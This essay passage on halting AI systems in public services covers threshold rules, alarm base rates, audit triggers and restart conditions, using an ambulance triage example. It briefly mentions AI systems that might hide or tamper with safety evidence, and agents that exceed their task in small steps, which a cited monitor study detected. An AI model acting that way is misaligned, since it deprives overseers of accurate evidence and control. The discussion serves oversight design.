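Even with nine standby staff on the payroll, the ambulance service's duty manager must decide how much evidence justifies switching off the triage software. A trigger is the evidence or event that permits or requires a halt. For an escalator, it is the sight of a trapped person, and for a chemical reactor, it may be a pressure that engineers chose years earlier. Triage software rarely has such a clear trigger. Call-takers may notice two calls with odd priorities in one evening without knowing whether they have found a fault or a coincidence.

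Anyone who decides on uncertain evidence may halt a sound system or leave a harmful one running, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Needless halts also disrupt service. The British rail company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

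### The threshold rule

Let p be the chance that the system is causing harm, H the harm that a halt would avert if it is, and C the cost of halting. Leaving the system on has an expected cost of p × H. Halting it costs C, whether or not there was a fault. Halting is therefore the better choice when p × H is greater than C, or

p > C / H.

Both quantities have to be in the same units, so somebody has to decide how many delayed ambulances are as bad as one missed cardiac arrest. This decision is a moral judgement as well as a calculation. H includes only the harm that the halt would prevent, so it leaves out patients the software has already harmed and mistakes that call-takers with question cards would make anyway.

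The rule assumes that the halt works. If it works only half the time, it averts half as much harm on average, and the threshold doubles. The rule also assumes a single, all-or-nothing decision by someone who cares only about the average result. A regulator who especially fears disasters might halt a system on weaker evidence.

If C is greater than H, the threshold is above 100%, so no amount of evidence could justify a halt. The threshold rises towards that level as a service's fallback decays, even if the AI system never changes.

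### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a fault in the software would do 100 units of harm in a day if nobody halted it. If a fallback is ready, halting does 2 units of harm, so a halt is justified when the probability of a fault is above 2%. Without a fallback, halting does 40 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 40%.

The service has an automatic alarm that catches 95% of faults and also goes off on 1% of days without a fault. Because faults occur on only one day in 1,000, about 9% of alarms indicate a real fault, though a manager who hears one might assume that the software is almost certainly faulty.

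Over 100,000 days, the software is faulty on 100, and the alarm sounds on 95 of them. It also sounds on 999 of the 99,900 days when the software is working properly. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, so p, the probability of a fault, is about 8.7% after an alarm. That is high enough to justify a halt if the fallback is ready, but far too low if it is not.

Whether to halt depends heavily on how common faults are. If they occur on one day in 100 just after an update, p after an alarm is about 49%, and even the service without a fallback should halt. A written trigger should therefore account for recent software changes. It should also account for the time of day, because C is very small on a fully staffed night.

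If staff get more than ten false alarms for every real one, they can also learn to explain the alarm away, as workers did at DuPont's La Porte plant. A second check is usually better than making the alarm less sensitive, because a less sensitive alarm would miss more faults.

### Waiting, or halting only a part

Suppose a nurse can listen to a sample of recent calls within an hour, and this check is as accurate as the alarm. If the alarm and the nurse both indicate a fault, p rises to about 90%. But a faulty system would do 20 of its 100 units of harm during that hour. The table gives the expected loss from each choice after the alarm sounds.

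| Choice | Ready fallback | No fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the software on | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Halt at once | 2 | 40 |
| Wait for the nurse, then halt only if the nurse finds a fault | 2.3 | 5.7 |

If a fallback is ready, the manager should halt the software first and let the nurse check while it is off. Otherwise, the manager should wait for the nurse's check before deciding whether to halt. If the harm came more slowly, waiting would be better in both cases.

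This calculation is valid only if the two checks are independent. If the nurse reads the software's transcripts instead of listening to the recordings, a transcription fault could make both the nurse and the alarm wrong.

Lawmakers can also make it safer to wait for evidence before halting a system. For certain actions, Perez proposes a compulsory delay between an AI system's instruction and any irreversible effect, so that a person has time to intervene. For example, a bank could hold a transfer before settlement, and a benefits agency could wait two days before cancelling someone's payments. An ambulance service could not do this, because the delay itself would harm patients.

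A partial halt changes the threshold more. Suppose that returning suspected cardiac arrests to staff causes 5 units of harm, even without the nine extra people, and prevents 80 of the 100 units expected from the fault. It is then justified if the probability of a fault is above about 6%, so the alarm alone is enough evidence. Extending this to a complete halt would cause another 35 units of harm and prevent at most another 20, so in this example it would be a mistake even if the fault were certain.

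Feldgoise and colleagues note that the extent of an incident may justify a broader, more disruptive intervention. Under the rule, the extra harm that each further step prevents must be weighed against the extra disruption it causes. Sometimes a regulator can reduce the danger without taking anything out of use. When the US road safety regulator dealt with Tesla's Autosteer feature in December 2023, the recall of about two million cars was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road.

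### How often harmful systems keep running

The best evidence on the second error is Perez's incident study, which found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of cases (972 of 1,213). He started with the 1,480 reported harms and near misses in the AI Incident Database in May 2026 and used 80 to develop his method. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each coded the remaining 1,400 without access to the other's answers. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

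The category "Nothing stopped it" includes some harms that were over in a moment. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete. No manager could have acted on a trigger in time to prevent the collision, though a better sensor might have prevented it.

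In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. These are the clearest candidates for the second error. In the other 632, something necessary was missing, and what was missing depended on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Authority to stop was missing | Technical means were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
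| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The split also depended on how independently the system acted. Authority was the missing element in 87% of cases involving tools that did not act on their own, but in only 14% of cases involving agents.

The physical row, which seems the most relevant to public infrastructure, is a weak guide to what a waterworks would lack if its dosing controller failed. Of the row's 51 technical gaps, 18 involve chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, and most of the others involve vehicles and robots.

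The two models gave the same answer in 91% of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, 80% on what stopped it and 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

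The 80% figure is fairly robust to these problems. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 82.6% had no stop. The split between authority and technical means is much less reliable because it depends on the rule that codes deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, authority would be missing in about 41% of the 632 cases, down from 80%.

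A database of reported incidents is unlikely to include a faulty system that its operator quietly switched off before anyone was hurt, so the true share of harmful systems that somebody stops may be higher than the study found. It also leaves out most sound systems that somebody halted for no good reason. The study therefore can't show whether people halt AI systems too rarely overall, or supply the p in the threshold rule. Its results do make it hard to believe that someone will usually step in once an AI system starts doing visible harm.

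### Whose knowledge counts

Knowledge about a triage model is scattered among its developer, the ambulance service, outside researchers and patients, whereas almost anyone can see that an escalator has trapped a person. Perez calls the question of whose knowledge counts "epistemic standing", and finds that most AI laws rely on the firms they regulate for this knowledge.

The developer often knows most about why a model fails, but it also has a reason to demand too much evidence before a halt. Suppose the developer would lose 2 units by halting the system and would bear only a tenth of the 100 units of harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its threshold for halting would be 20%, so it would leave the system on after the alarm. The public's threshold would be 2% if it also lost 2 units from the halt.

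The developer's evidence may also become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and might be good at hiding evidence. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence, but Perez considers these a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence.

Employees can sometimes correct their employer's account. California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A model that misjudges cardiac arrests in one region might not count as such a danger, so an engineer at the developer who reported it could have less protection.

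The operator sees what happened to the patients, which can be stronger evidence than any alarm. Suppose two calls in one evening are for patients in cardiac arrest, and the software gives both a low priority. Sound software that misses 1% of arrests would miss both on about one in 10,000 evenings with two such calls. Software with a fault that makes it miss half would miss both on one in four. If faults occur on one day in 1,000, the chance that the software is faulty is about 71%, which justifies a halt even without a fallback. If both callers had the same strong accent, the fault may be narrower, and returning similar calls to staff may be enough.

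European law gives too little weight to what operators know. After a serious incident, the operator must inform the provider before the authority. Perez would have operators inform both at once and would give operators access to the provider's test records. He would also require the authority to evaluate the system when an operator presents credible evidence, and to give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. Airlines depend less on their suppliers because they employ engineers and monitor flight data themselves. A small ambulance service could not afford that alone, but a region's services could share a few analysts.

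Outside researchers may find a fault that neither the developer nor the operator has looked for. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can issue a formal alert about a general-purpose model, which may lead the Commission to evaluate the model. The panel can't compel access or require anyone to act on its findings. Requiring a prompt answer to a well-documented report would be much safer than giving every researcher the power to force a halt, which could let a mistaken or malicious report shut down an ambulance line.

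Patients and their families are in the weakest position. A person in the EU can complain to the market surveillance authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. One complaint is weak evidence about a system that handles thousands of calls, though ten similar complaints from the same town are strong evidence, but only if somebody collects them in one place. The people affected may notice a problem before any auditor does, as when residents taste too much chlorine in their water.

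### Turning an audit finding into a trigger

Before an audit finding can trigger a halt, the operator, provider and regulator have to agree on which result counts, who must act on it and by when.

For the ambulance service, the agreement might say that software that misses less than 1% of cardiac arrests can stay on. If it misses between 1% and 5%, staff must ask every caller about breathing from the next shift, and the provider has 30 days to fix the fault. If it misses more than 5%, the service must shut it down as soon as enough call-takers are at their desks. The auditor would send the result to all three parties on the same day.

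Results near a boundary need careful interpretation. If an auditor plays 300 recordings and the software misses six arrests, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The finding justifies the breathing question, which takes little effort, but not shutting the software down at the peak. The auditor could play another thousand recordings before anyone considers a shutdown.

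Connecticut has taken nearly the opposite approach. It plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which up to five independent organisations will check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Their evidence will be admissible in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not in civil or administrative enforcement by the state. This may persuade more companies to volunteer, but a state regulator who read a damning result would have to build a separate case.

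Reporting laws have a similar gap. Perez points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's statute specifies what the recipient of a report must do next. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours. Both states require disclosure to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

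### Automatic triggers or official discretion?

An automatic trigger acts quickly, applies the same rule to every company and cannot be lobbied, but it responds only to what engineers thought to measure. An official can consider unusual evidence and the condition of the fallback system, but may be slow, badly informed or under political pressure.

Staff may not follow a written rule for when to halt a system. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. They probably expect to correct the problem in the next few seconds, and usually do. A duty manager who has seen the software recover from odd behaviour before may also wait instead of halting it. The airline industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

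Gradual changes are difficult for both methods. An AI agent may go beyond its task through a series of small steps, none of which would justify a halt on its own. In one study that Perez cites, an automatic monitor detected about 95% of such violations, on average between three and four steps in advance. A service would also need to know how often the monitor raises false alarms, because it can't calculate p from the detection rate alone.

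California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, would have combined an automatic halt for companion chatbots with a human decision about what happened next. If a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the conversation.

The threshold rule suggests which halts in public services to automate and which to leave to people. Automatic triggers suit halts that cause little disruption or must happen faster than a person can decide, such as closing a dosing valve when chlorine rises too high. People should decide on disruptive halts when there is time for a second check. The ambulance service could automatically send suspected cardiac arrests to staff whenever the alarm sounds, and let the duty manager decide on a complete shutdown at peak demand.

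Somebody also has to decide what happens if the responsible person doesn't answer. If a full halt would do little harm, it should go ahead. Otherwise, the partial halt should continue while the service phones the next person on the list.

An attacker who learned how to trigger an automatic halt could use it to disrupt the service. Limiting how much an automatic halt can stop would reduce that risk, which is another reason to keep the first step small.

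### Starting the system again

The threshold rule also applies to restarts. C continues to accrue while the software is off, so the service should restart it once the chance of a remaining fault falls below C/H. That threshold is 2% with a ready fallback and 40% without one. Without a fallback, managers could therefore be right to restart software that still had a 30% chance of being faulty, because people would also be harmed by waiting in the queue. The services that depend most on AI will tend to restart it on the weakest evidence that it is fixed, unless somebody sets conditions for restarting before the halt.

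The first condition is that evidence is preserved. If the provider overwrites the faulty version, nobody can tell whether the correction dealt with the cause. Perez recommends keeping essential records offline, where the AI system can't reach them, and testing that people can restore them.

The second is a tested correction. The triage firm could make its software recognise the two patients it missed by adding phrases from their calls, so the test has to use other recordings. It should also include minor cases, because software that gave every call top priority would never miss a cardiac arrest, but the service would soon run out of ambulances.

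A halt can end once a correction has been tested, even if the failure has not been fully explained. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, they let each aircraft fly again once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. They set no date for the fleet's return and did not wait for the accident investigation to end. This flexibility is valuable for language models because engineers may never learn exactly why a model misinterpreted a caller's words. Having staff always ask whether the patient is breathing, regardless of the software's output, may still remove most of the danger.

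Next, someone other than the provider should confirm that the correction works. The duty manager, who wants the queue to end, is a poor choice. An auditor who already knows the software could do it, preferably against a published standard. When Claude Fable 5 returned, its customers had no such standard.

Perez proposes that each emergency order name the conditions for a restart and the person who may certify that the system meets them. Each order would also expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. Expiry protects companies from a halt that officials have forgotten, but it could also put dangerous software back in use because somebody missed a deadline. The operator's own duty to suspend a risky system should therefore continue after the order lapses.

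The last condition is a staged return. The software could first run without sending its priorities to the dispatcher, then handle calls on a fully staffed night, and finally return at the peak. The service handles about ten cardiac arrests a week. If the software still misses half of them, a week's trial will almost certainly reveal it. If it misses 2%, the trial has about an 82% chance of revealing nothing, and collecting 300 arrests from live calls would take about seven months. The service therefore needs the recordings to find small faults and the trial to find large ones that the recordings failed to reproduce.

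The nine extra call-takers should stay through the first few peaks after the restart. While they are there, halting the software again would cause little disruption, so one missed cardiac arrest may be enough to justify a halt.
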